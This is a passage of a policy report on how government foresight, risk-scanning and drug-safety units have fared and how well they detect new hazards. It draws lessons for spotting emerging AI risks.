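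The report's timetable increased the danger because it comes out every four years, near the start of a presidential term. Staff therefore do much of the work under one administration and may need the next one's approval to publish. The group's immediate superiors could not defend it either, because Gabbard had already removed the council's leaders. ODNI said those leaders had leaked classified information. In April 2025 the council had also concluded that Venezuela's government was not coordinating a criminal gang's operations, which undercut the White House's legal reasoning (The Washington Times, 2026).

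Gabbard needed no new law for any of this. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, observes that ODNI tightened its control over analysts without a change in the related laws or an executive order altering the analysts' mission. Congress had established the National Intelligence Council by statute, but the futures group was only a part of it.

ODNI later listed the removal of "politicized offices" and a 40% cut in its workforce among its achievements. Its leadership then changed again. *Estimating the estimators*, an essay on intelligence analysis, cites a CBS News report that the new head, Pulte, dismissed six staff and sent 45 back to their home agencies in June 2026. An analyst who had won Gabbard's confidence would have had to win Pulte's within a year.

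### An office of one

The SEC's Office of Risk Assessment shrank, though nobody ordered it to close. William Donaldson, then SEC chairman, announced plans for the office in 2003, after a run of corporate scandals. Its staff would look for new kinds of fraud and illegal behaviour so that the SEC could "head off major problems before they occur".

The office opened in 2004, and Donaldson left the SEC the following year. Its director, Charles Fishkin, left around the beginning of 2007, and his post stayed empty for more than a year. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC's former chief accountant Lynn Turner told Congress that the office was down to one person by that February (Compliance Week quotes his testimony).

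Jonathan Sokobin, who became director of the Office of Risk Assessment at the end of February 2008, did not dispute that the office had nearly disappeared, but he objected to the implication that the SEC had given up on managing risk. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets still had 30 people working on risk management, 22 of whom concentrated on securities firms, according to Compliance Week. The Office of Risk Assessment had never been responsible for the risks investment banks took.

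Turner's figure is therefore sound, but it does little to explain the crisis. A fully staffed office might have missed the danger in mortgage securities, or noticed it but had no authority over the banks. The 30 other staff already had firms to supervise, so they could not replace a team free to look outside the divisions' usual subjects.

In written testimony quoted by Wheelhouse Advisors (2008), Turner also reported that the SEC's enforcement division shrank from 1,338 people in 2005 to 1,192 in 2007, a fall of 11%. An enforcement team that loses a tenth of its staff still brings cases, and lawyers, judges and newspapers notice if it stops. People are less likely to notice when an office that looks for new problems loses nearly all its staff, because no cases collapse or deadlines get missed as a result.

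When the SEC (2008) announced Sokobin's appointment, it described a major initiative to bring together its work on market risks. It also promised to double the office's professional staff that year, which would have meant an increase from one person to two if Turner's count was right.

In September 2009 the SEC merged the office with the agency's economists to form the Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation, which it renamed the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis in 2013. The merged division was much less likely to disappear, because it also analyses the costs and benefits of proposed rules, work that other officials need. The SEC's need for economists grew in 2011, when a federal court struck down one of its rules because the economic analysis was inadequate. But the merger also made it easier for managers to divert risk staff to work that a court might check.

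### What each office lacked

Reporting directly to the leader protects a unit from everyone below that leader. Middle managers cannot rewrite its reports or borrow its staff. But because the unit doesn't need their goodwill, it may have few allies when the leader changes. Managers whose plans it questioned have no reason to defend it, and the new leader did not choose it.

| Office | What it rested on | Who could close or starve it | What outsiders could check |
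|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment | A Pentagon directive | Defence secretary | Very little, because most assessments were secret |
| Strategic Futures Group | Its place inside a council created by law | Director of national intelligence | Published forecasts, but mostly of events many years away |
| SEC Office of Risk Assessment | An SEC chairman's initiative | Later SEC chairmen | Little beyond its stated purpose |

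A public record of their work would not have been enough by itself to protect these offices. The Strategic Futures Group had the most visible work of the three, and publishing it gave opponents something to object to. A unit's record probably protects it only if an independent body has assessed the work, because a new leader who calls the work poor then has to contradict that body as well as the authors.

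### How much a law helps

The history of one senior Pentagon post is a rough test of what legal status adds. Defence secretaries could once change the rank of their chief official for relations with Congress on their own authority, and did so repeatedly. Elliot Richardson raised the post to assistant secretary in 1973, Harold Brown lowered it in 1977, Caspar Weinberger raised it in the early 1980s, and Les Aspin lowered it in 1993. Late that year Congress wrote the higher rank into law, where it has stayed for more than thirty years. An obscure research office might not get the same support, because Congress had an unusual interest in the official who deals with it.

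In December 2016 Congress required the assistant secretary for special operations to report directly to the defence secretary, but the Pentagon did not put this into effect until November 2020. Congress also created the post of chief management officer, the department's third-highest civilian, which took effect in February 2018, and abolished it less than three years later.

Federal law requires the director of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to give guidance on whether new weapons work. In May 2025, two months after closing the Office of Net Assessment, Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut staff and drop any functions that were redundant or that the law did not require. The office survived, but *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.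 A law that names an office but sets no minimum staff can leave a future leader free to cut the office until it can no longer do its job properly.

The law still affected what the public learned. A Senate report on the annual defence bill asked for a review of the reorganisation, and GAO published a report describing the damage. While the director's post at the SEC was vacant, nobody had to explain why in public.

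Funding from outside the annual budget also offers limited protection. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Office of Financial Research in the Treasury to study threats to the financial system and funded it through fees on large financial companies. The first Trump administration was still able to cut its staff because the law left Treasury officials with influence over how much the office spent.

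Requiring a second party's consent to close an office is a stronger protection. Suppose each new defence secretary has a 10% chance of wanting to close an office. The office's chance of surviving twelve secretaries is 0.9¹², or 28%. If Congress must also agree, and does so one time in four, the chance of closure under each secretary falls to 2.5% and the chance of surviving all twelve rises to 74%. The real gain would be smaller, because the president's party often controls Congress, so Congress and the secretary may want to close the same offices.

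Protection from Congress would also protect a bad office. A fixed term, with an outside review before renewal, would at least give the office's critics a regular chance to prove their case, and the proposal for CAISI+ described earlier includes both. The reviewers would need to read the office's failed ideas as well as its successes, and they should not include anyone whose programme the office has criticised.

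## Government foresight units, and how often scans find what later matters

Singapore and the United Kingdom have both tried to make foresight a routine part of government, so that it would not depend on a single patron as the American offices did. Their programmes offer lessons on how scanners can reach policymakers. Conservation scientists and health services provide better evidence on whether scanners are right, because they have checked old scans against later events.

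### Singapore's two programmes

In the late 1980s, Singapore's defence ministry began experimenting with scenario planning, in which officials test their plans against several possible futures. In 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*. The government renamed it the Strategic Policy Office in 2003.

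Two shocks then persuaded ministers that they also needed to look for early signs of trouble. In December 2001 the security services arrested members of Jemaah Islamiyah, an extremist network that was planning bombings in Singapore, and in 2003 the respiratory virus SARS killed 33 people there. A review of national security followed in 2004. The next year Tony Tan, the deputy prime minister, announced a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) programme "to help us anticipate and deal with shocks to our system" (quoted in RSIS, 2020).

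Part of RAHS is a shared software platform on which agencies work together to detect emerging threats and opportunities, according to Ng (2013) in *Whole-of-government integrated risk management in Singapore*. Its users look for what futurists call weak signals, which are early clues to what may happen. The office that runs RAHS belongs to the national security secretariat, which is also part of the Prime Minister's Office. In January 2012 the office reorganised its work into a Think Centre, a Solutions Centre and an Experimentation Centre, its director told Brockmann (2013) in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*.

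Peter Ho, then head of the civil service, founded the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 as a think tank inside the policy office. Brunswick Group's *What are the odds* says it has about a dozen staff. The centre's work is close to open exploration, though it is done through reading and discussion. It studies possible blind spots and does long-term research without a fixed end point, and its *Foresight 2014* (2014) says it is free to take up subjects that nobody yet considers urgent. Its outside fellows include the historian Adam Tooze and the science fiction writer Ken Liu.

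Ministries receive this work through several channels. Ng's slides show that scenario planning is part of the government's annual planning and budget cycles, so ministries see the scenarios at about the time they request funding. Senior officials from different ministries exchange views in a Strategic Futures Network, and the centre trains civil servants. Several agencies have also set up their own foresight teams.

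Since 2015 the centre has been part of a Strategy Group that coordinates the whole government. One official, Charlene Han, now directs both futures work and strategic planning, so the futures team's findings can quickly reach the people who set national priorities. But the planning team's job is to align ministries with the national agenda, while the futures team's job is to notice what that agenda overlooks. If the two compete for Han's attention, planning may take priority because it has the deadlines.

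It is hard to judge how well this works because so many of the published accounts come from Singapore's government itself. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* says that its efforts "are not just marginal add-ons", but a government publication would be expected to say so about its own work. COVID-19 was a poor test because any country that remembered SARS already had coronavirus outbreaks on its list of risks. The units' survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the units have never faced an incoming administration that distrusted the last one's staff.

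### The Day review in Britain

British governments have started and stopped horizon scanning many times. The Cabinet Office scrapped a security-minded scanning team in 2010 and had to rebuild the capacity three years later. Ross (2013), in *Civil servants have built a telescope*, thought this showed a remarkable lack of foresight. A network of government futures analysts, nicknamed the FAN club, also closed in 2010. Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, told MPs that a senior academic had counted nine or ten attempts to revive horizon scanning since about the 1950s, all of which had failed (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2013).

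In 2012 Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, asked Day to review how departments scanned for future risks. Day found that the work wasn't reaching anyone. The defence ministry, for example, produced a long report on global trends that he rated very highly, but most of the rest of government didn't know it existed. He had expected to find too few trained people, but there was no serious shortage.

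Day found that much of the scanning was "self-initiated", aimed at no particular reader, and often unintelligible to the officials who might have used it. Analysts passed finished reports "over the wall" to policy staff, with no arrangement for following them up. Ministers and officials were too busy with immediate problems to discuss something that might not matter for decades.

The government accepted all his recommendations. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) describes the resulting committee of senior officials under Heywood, working-level committee under Day, and small secretariat. Both committees could commission scans across departments, and Heywood's committee began with demographic change. Day relied on groups of specialists from existing departmental teams because he thought one large central unit would become bureaucratic and encourage groupthink. Senior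 readers would get papers of five or six pages.

These changes addressed the problem of unread reports by letting the readers choose the subjects. A scan commissioned by a permanent secretary will have at least one interested reader, but it will usually concern something the permanent secretary has already thought of. In Day's review, "self-initiated" was a criticism, but a team looking for unlisted hazards needs to do mostly self-initiated work. A government could let scanners choose some subjects themselves and guarantee those papers a reader and a reply.

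Day's definition of horizon scanning also excludes unfamiliar hazards that are close. It covers risks and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term", which in Britain lasts up to five years. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) still uses this definition. The limit stops scanners from being drawn into the current crisis, but new hazards can cause harm much sooner than five years. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign of trouble and the Hugging Face breach.

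### What MPs objected to

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the new programme and reported in May 2014. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). Everyone on the new bodies was a civil servant. Even the emerging technologies group, whose 22 members included officials from the Treasury and the Northern Ireland Executive, had nobody from industry or a university. The committee also criticised weak oversight by ministers and the lack of a web page about the programme.

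Day had told the MPs that he meant to bring in outsiders after the first year. He had also promised to publish unclassified work by default, but by December 2013 only one exercise had completed the full process and none had been published.

MPs wanted better use of the Foresight Unit, a team in the Government Office for Science. They thought it had little influence because its parent office sat in the business department, so they recommended moving that office to the Cabinet Office. The government's response in July 2014 promised more openness. The Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning* (2014) lists a new web presence and regular blog posts. The secretariat had already merged with the science office's scanning team that March, but ministers saw no "compelling reasons" to move the office itself. That November, Miller was still complaining that the government had failed to involve a wider range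 of people, Research Professional News reported.

The programme lasted longer than some people predicted. In SOIF's *Will the UK Government’s new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, a group of foresight practitioners expected this cycle to be even shorter than the last. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016), the joint team was still running in January 2016 and the cabinet secretary still had ultimate responsibility. The science office has kept producing foresight work since then, including the AI scenarios described earlier.

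Nobody settled how to tell whether the programme was working. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Science and Technology Committee that more than 100 officials had been trained and that an online toolkit had over 530 users, though he doubted that the number of users was a useful measure. Day proposed to judge scans by their effect on policy and strategy in a yearly review. The secretariat would probably carry out that review, and so would be judging work it had helped to produce. Oliver Letwin, a Cabinet Office minister, had argued to the same committee that people who do the scanning are the least able to judge whether it is going in the right direction. He therefore thought it made sense that Heywood had asked Day, who came from outside the field, to carry out the earlier review, but Day then became one of the people in charge.

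Influence is also an awkward standard for exploratory work, because the quickest way to influence policy is to study what ministers are already working on. HM Government's examples to the inquiry include a 2004 report on flooding, which shaped a twenty-year strategy, and a 2006 report on infectious diseases, which helped bring about a £55 million investment in diagnostic technology. These are real achievements, but floods and epidemics were already widely recognised risks. A 2007 report on obesity also influenced national strategy, and in 2011 ministers set the aim of a sustained fall in excess weight by 2020. Obesity among English adults did not fall over that period, so a scan that changes policy may still not reduce the problem.

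### How conservationists choose fifteen topics

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how growing the crops might affect wildlife, and the harm became clear only later. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist, thought they could have foreseen it if anyone had been looking. This led to an annual scan, which began in 2009 (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019, *Conservation issues on the horizon*).

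The scan has four main steps:

1. **Nomination.** Each participant submits two to five issues that could affect wildlife conservation and that few conservationists know about. Participants draw on their own research and canvass colleagues. In one year they consulted about 830 people.
2. **Anonymous scoring.** Participants privately score every issue on the combined list.
3. **Discussion.** They investigate the highest-ranked issues and argue about them at a workshop.
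4. **Rescoring.** They score the discussed issues again, privately, and publish the top 15.

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (2026) reports that 26 people in the seventeenth scan scored 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15.

Scoring before the discussion captures what each person thinks before a confident colleague has spoken. Scoring again afterwards lets people change their minds without having to admit it in front of the others. The organisers also rank topics by the median score instead of the mean, to stop one enthusiast from pushing a topic up the list. Suppose five people give one topic 300, 320, 340, 360 and 1,000 points, and another 400, 410, 420, 430 and 440. The first topic has the higher mean (464 against 420) only because of one person's score, and it has the lower median (340 against 420).

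But the enthusiast may be the only participant who understands the subject. Grant panels have the same weakness with unfamiliar proposals, and using a median makes it slightly worse. The organisers have had particular trouble finding people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, so a lone expert on one of them is likely to be outvoted.

In 2019 the scan's total budget was £9,000 a year, from a public research council and a bird charity that asked for minimal paperwork. That excludes the participants' time, which is most of the real cost. If 26 people each gave five days, at an assumed £500 a day, they would be donating £65,000 of work a year. The small budget makes the programme easy to keep going, provided enough specialists enjoy taking part.

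### What became of the first fifteen

After the tenth scan, the organisers and several colleagues looked up what had happened to the 15 topics from 2009 (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019, *Ten years on*). They traced each topic through the scientific literature and the news, and asked 12 conservation organisations about their work on it. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become prominent and had wide effects. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

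Of the 15 topics, 11 (73%) had grown to at least moderate importance, but only 5 (33%) had become major. A unit could therefore make the same scan look more successful by quoting the higher figure. With only 15 topics, chance also has a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure runs from about 48% to 89%.

The grading was generous in at least one respect, because it relied on literature and news coverage, which measure attention more directly than harm. Synthetic meat counted among the five successes in 2019, although no restaurant sold meat grown from animal cells until December 2020. People were certainly discussing it in 2019, but it is unclear whether it had affected any wild species.

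Vague predictions can also look more accurate in hindsight. Some later development will almost certainly fit a topic as broad as "environmental uses of mobile sensors", whereas a forecast that lionfish will colonise a named part of the Atlantic can clearly turn out wrong. Specific issues are therefore easier to grade, though Sutherland and Ockendon prefer them because people find vague ones hard to respond to. The graders included the people who had run the scan. They counted three topics as never having emerged, which suggests they were willing to record failures, but grades from outsiders working from the original wording would have been more convincing.

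A better test would also follow the rejected nominations. The 2026 scan, for instance, left 81 of its 96 nominations unpublished. In 2036, reviewers could grade all 96 without knowing which ones the panel had chosen. If 70% of the published issues had grown in importance, and 65% of the rejected ones had too, the scoring and the workshop would have added almost nothing.

In their review of ten years of scans, Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence of a relationship between participants' expertise and the topics they chose. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that experts will promote their own fields. Anonymous scoring by a mixed group may explain the result, although the review had no comparison group that worked differently.

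Organisations are not required to respond to the list. The share of surveyed organisations working on a topic rose for nine topics and fell for six, which is only modest evidence that the scan influenced them. Scientists had been publishing on microplastics in the sea for decades before the first scan, and conservation groups would probably have taken up the subject without it.

### Testing a health service's early warnings

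Health services scan for new drugs and devices so that they can plan for the cost and decide which ones to assess fully. These scans are easier to check because scanners record a prediction about each product and can see a few years later what effect it had. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, treated the predictions of England's National Horizon Scanning Centre like the results of a medical test. Three to five years after each prediction, experts judged the technology's actual impact.

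The two measures that matter most are *sensitivity*, the share of important developments that the scanners flagged, and *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged items that proved important. A unit can raise sensitivity by flagging everything, and it can usually raise positive predictive value by flagging only what looks nearly certain, so neither measure is informative alone.

Simpson and colleagues report percentages with margins of error. The counts below are reconstructed from those figures and match them closely, though slightly different counts would also fit.

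| | Proved important | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as important | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

From these,

sensitivity = 5 ÷ (5 + 2) = 71%

positive predictive value = 5 ÷ (5 + 30) = 14%

The centre flagged 35 of the 118 technologies. Five of these were among the seven that later proved important, and the other 30 were false alarms. Picking 35 at random would have caught only about two of the seven. Investigating all 35 is worthwhile if early notice of one important technology is worth more than seven investigations.

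The study also reports that 98% of the technologies the centre did not flag turned out to be unimportant. That is only slightly higher than the share of all the technologies that were unimportant, which was 94% on the reconstructed counts. Because only about seven technologies proved important, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%.

When real hazards are rarer, a much larger share of warnings are false alarms. The centre correctly left 73% of the technologies that did not matter unflagged. Suppose a team looking for new AI hazards had the same skill, but only 1% of the oddities it examined were real hazards. By Bayes' rule, only 2.6% of its warnings would be right. A manager who compared the two teams by their false alarms would wrongly conclude that the AI team was much worse. AI researchers also lack the health scanners' main advantage, which is that a new drug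 spends years in trials that leave public records. There are no similar records to consult for a hazard that nobody has named yet.

A successful warning can look like a mistake. Simpson and colleagues point out that early warning systems exist partly to control how a technology spreads, so a good warning may reduce the impact that the experts later measure. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives a similar example from conservation, unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements partly averted. It describes the scan's aim as preparedness rather than accuracy. That is fair, but if a unit can explain away every false alarm as a disaster averted, nobody can show that it is useless, so it should have to name the decision that averted the harm and who made it.

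*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain's network of health assessment agencies flagged 338 new technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the network's main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, and the scanners had spotted all of these three years ahead. But the scan is meant to supply topics for assessment, so some technologies may have been assessed because the scanners flagged them. A full assessment also shows only that officials thought a technology was worth studying.

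ECRI Institute, an American non-profit that studies medical technology, said it was surprised by how few forecasters check their own record. It checked 20 of its early predictions about four technologies and found 15 accurate, but it compared them with its own updated forecasts. If the later forecasts were wrong in the same way, the early ones would still have counted as accurate.

### Counting what scanners missed

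A conservation scan can be graded on the 15 topics it published, but its sensitivity is unknown because nobody has a complete list of what it should have included. The English health study reports a sensitivity of 71%, but it started from technologies the centre had made predictions about. It could not count technologies the centre had never noticed as misses, so the 71% measures how well the staff sorted what they had already found.

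In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) tried to deal with this by comparing the same centre's work on drugs with databases kept by its users and foreign counterparts. The centre may have missed anything important that appeared on another list but not on its own. Singapore's health agency made a similar comparison on a smaller scale. It identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023, and in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared those it had studied in depth with a Canadian agency's top ten trends.

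Ecologists use a method for counting animals that could take this further. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch, and estimate the whole population from how many marked fish turn up again. Suppose one scanning team finds 40 hazards, a second team finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is

N = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so both missed about 10. This estimate is too low if the teams think alike. If they had read the same journals and found 28 hazards in common, the formula would give a total of about 43. They would have found 42 between them and would believe they had missed only one. Two AI companies whose researchers trained together and read the same papers would have this problem, and so would several government bodies that all rely on the AI Security Institute.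 The method also can't count hazards that neither team could have detected.

The easiest precaution is for a unit to record each signal in specific terms from the start, including those it rejects, with a rough probability and a date for checking. Someone outside the unit can then grade these records, and can also list the surprises of the past few years and look for each in the unit's files. The Bank of England has had its horizon scanning reviewed from outside the scanning team, though not in this way. Its governing body, the Court, requested the review from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office in December 2023, and the Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* (2025) appeared 18 months later.

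### Europe's legal duty to look for new food risks

The European Union founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after crises such as mad cow disease. Article 34 of its founding law requires it to search systematically for emerging risks, so the work could not be ended without changing the law, even if a minister lost interest. However, the article sets no minimum staff or budget for the work.

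EFSA counts a risk as emerging if it comes from a newly identified hazard to which people may have significant exposure, or from an unexpected rise in exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard. The second half of the definition is useful because a toxin that scientists have understood for decades can become a new problem when warmer seas bring it to different coasts, and a list of known toxins would give no warning of the move.

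Staff at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and a network of experts from national food agencies collect signals from scientific papers, news reports and their own contacts. Someone writes a short briefing on each promising signal. The network then discusses whether it involves a new hazard, greater exposure, a newly vulnerable group or a new cause of change, and whether the evidence is sound enough to continue. Most signals that pass are still only "emerging issues", which deserve more data or closer watching. EFSA keeps the word "risk" for cases with enough evidence to support it. The "emerging issue" category lets a national expert raise something odd without first proving that it is dangerous.

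The law is strongest when EFSA suspects a serious emerging risk but lacks the evidence to confirm it. EFSA must then ask national governments, other EU agencies and the European Commission for what they know, and they must reply urgently. It must send its evaluation to the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments. Article 34 does not require any of them to respond, because EFSA assesses risks and leaves the decisions to others.

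A similar rule for AI would let a safety institute that had one puzzling transcript ask every developer whether they had seen anything like it, and would require them to answer.

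## Medicines regulators' teams for detecting unknown side effects

European medicines regulators go further than the food safety authority in requiring responses to early warnings. An official who receives a warning about a drug has 30 days to accept it or decline it with reasons, and companies must act on the regulators' final recommendations.

Specialists call this work *pharmacovigilance*. It starts from the assumption that every new medicine goes on sale with some side effects that nobody has found yet.

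### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a company tests a drug on 3,000 people, and the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that the trial contains no case at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will get liver failure. The company would need a trial of about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case would prove little, because people also get liver failure for other reasons.

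A larger trial will still miss a side effect if it leaves out the people at risk. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children around the world were born with severe malformations, many with shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

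Governments then made it easier for doctors to report suspected side effects. Britain introduced its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from several countries in 1968. Specialists call these reports *spontaneous* because doctors, pharmacists or patients send them after noticing something, rather than as part of a study. The sender does not need proof, and nobody has to name the hazard in advance.

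EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects, held reports on 17.9 million cases by the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That year, the agency (EMA) and its national counterparts used the database to investigate some odd effects. Several cancer drugs seemed to cause skin reactions around tattoos, which a safety team would be unlikely to think of when listing dangers before a trial. Another cancer drug made patients' eyelashes grow. A prostate cancer drug interfered with a laboratory test, making patients appear to have too much of a heart medicine in their blood.

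### From a suspicion to a warning

A signal may suggest a new link between a medicine and a reaction, or a new aspect of a known link, such as a side effect that starts to appear more often or in younger patients. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out six steps for managing signals.

| Step | Who acts | What they decide | Time allowed |
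|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA for medicines authorised across the EU, national agencies for the rest, and companies | Whether a medicine and a reaction deserve a closer look | Screening at least every six months |
| Validation | Whoever detected the signal | Whether the evidence suggests something new | No fixed limit |
| Confirmation | The safety committee member responsible for the medicine, or a lead country | Whether the full committee should consider it | 30 days |
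| Prioritisation | The safety committee | How urgent it is, and who should lead the work | At a committee meeting |
| Assessment | Companies supply data and a committee member leads the analysis | Whether the medicine probably causes the harm | Usually two months for companies and 60 days for the committee |
| Recommendation | The safety committee | What should change | Publication within a month of the meeting |

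The safety committee is the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, or PRAC.

Staff validate a signal mostly by examining individual case reports. They remove duplicates and check whether the medicine's leaflet already mentions the reaction. They also ask whether the reaction began after the patient took the medicine, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking it, and whether anything else could explain it. A plausible biological mechanism strengthens the case, but its absence doesn't rule out the signal. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires an identifiable causal path before the company will track a new risk.

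The official responsible for confirmation may refuse, for example because the evidence is too weak or another procedure already covers the problem, but must give a reason. The reason goes to EMA and the committee, and EMA passes it on to companies. It also stays in a shared tracking system, where later officials can look it up.

The committee can ask for more data, require a new study, change the information given to doctors and patients, or call for a formal review of whether the medicine should stay on sale. Companies must by law keep their product information in line with the published recommendations, and makers of generic copies have to follow them too, as the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains. In one 2018 case, companies had two or three months to submit the change.

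These timetables are slow for an emergency, so a company that finds a problem with a potentially major effect on patients should tell the authorities within three working days.

### What happened to the signals of 2025

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports received after medicines went on sale, including follow-ups | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| – closed without validation | 894 |
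| – kept under observation | 99 |
| – still under review at the end of the year | 175 |
| – assessed by the committee | 33 |
| Further signals from national agencies that the committee assessed | 27 |
| Total the committee assessed | 60 |
| – led to new product information | 26 |
| – needed only routine monitoring | 12 |
| – still open at the end of the year | 21 |
| – led to a formal review of the medicine | 1 |

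The European Medicines Agency closed 894 potential signals, three quarters of the total, and fewer than 3% of the total reached the committee. The agency reports the closures to the European Parliament as ordinary work.

Of the 39 signals that reached the committee and had an outcome by the end of the year, 26 led to new product information. That is a positive predictive value of 67%, far higher than the English health scanners' 14%. The comparison favours the committee because it reviews only signals that others have already filtered, and because new wording in a leaflet means that a link is plausible enough to mention, not that it is proven. The table also omits the potential signals that national agencies discarded.

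The number of potential signals EMA reviews has fallen steadily, from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 in 2025. Better filtering or a weaker search could explain the decline, and the counts alone don't show which.

Companies contributed very little through a scheme that ran from February 2018 until a new regulation ended it in 2025, in which they notified the authorities of signals they had found in the EU database. They sent 61 notices in almost eight years, and regulators judged 13 valid and confirmed one. The number of notices understates what companies found, because they could also report a signal in a routine safety update or apply directly to change the medicine's leaflet. Still, a plan that relies on AI developers to volunteer warnings about their own products will probably need other sources as well.

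### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can read 1.77 million reports a year closely, so regulators use software to look for reactions that appear unusually often with a particular medicine. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the reaction with the medicine, and *b* is the number of the medicine's other reports. The letters *c* and *d* stand for the same two counts across all other medicines. Take these illustrative data:

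| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,300 | 99,500 |

Liver failure makes up 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04 of the drug's reports and 200 ÷ 99,500 = 0.00201 of everyone else's, so

PRR = 0.04 ÷ 0.00201 ≈ 20

If the drug were like the others, analysts would expect about one report of liver failure among its 500, but they have 20. That easily exceeds the usual threshold of twice the expected number. It also meets two criteria that are often added, a minimum of three reports and a check that chance is an unlikely explanation.

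That makes it a signal, but it does not show that the drug damages the liver. Doctors might prescribe it mostly to people who already have liver disease. Nor does a ratio of 20 mean that patients are 20 times as likely to suffer liver failure, because the formula uses counts of reports, which don't show how many people took the drug. The ratio also depends on how many reports the drug attracts for other side effects. If there had been 80 of those instead of 480, the same 20 cases would give a ratio of about 100.

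Publicity can push the ratio either way. Suppose a newspaper links the drug to liver failure, and doctors send in 40 old cases that they had never thought worth reporting. The drug now has 60 such reports out of 540, and the ratio jumps to 55, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Now suppose instead that the scandal concerns a different drug and brings in 2,000 reports of liver failure. Those reports enter the comparison group, and the first drug's ratio falls to

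(20/500) ÷ (2,200/101,500) ≈ 1.8

which is below the threshold. Statisticians call this *masking*. A European working group recently assessed whether COVID-19 had produced it in databases of this kind.

Under-reporting does not distort the ratio if it is uniform. If doctors everywhere reported half as many reactions of every kind, all four numbers would halve and the ratio would stay at 20. The ratio falls when doctors fail to suspect one drug in particular. If they had recognised it as a possible cause in only 2 of the 20 cases, the ratio would be about 2.1, and there would be too few reports to pass the usual minimum.

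Doctors are much quicker to suspect a drug when the harm is bizarre than when it looks like an ordinary illness. Suppose a painkiller raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. A doctor with 50 patients on it would expect one heart attack every 16 months instead of one every two years, a difference no doctor could notice. EMA's guidance allows for such missed harms by telling staff to use scientific judgement and all relevant sources, so they can still look more closely at a drug-event pair with an unremarkable ratio.

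### The dispute over Vioxx

The American company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, mainly to people with arthritis. In 2000 a trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, which ruled out that explanation, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

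Two months later, David Graham, a safety officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee that superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. Managers described the dispute as normal scientific review. Graham and colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

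Graham's larger complaint was about how the agency divided its work. The Office of New Drugs reviewed and approved medicines. A much smaller Office of Drug Safety monitored them afterwards, but it could only advise, and the office that had approved a drug decided whether to restrict it. Officials who have approved a drug have a reason to doubt evidence that they were wrong. The arrangement has some justification, because those officials also know the drug's benefits best, and a team that hears only about side effects may come to think that every drug should be withdrawn. But the National Academies found that the safety office's involvement varied from one review office to another.

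### Who pays for watching a drug after approval

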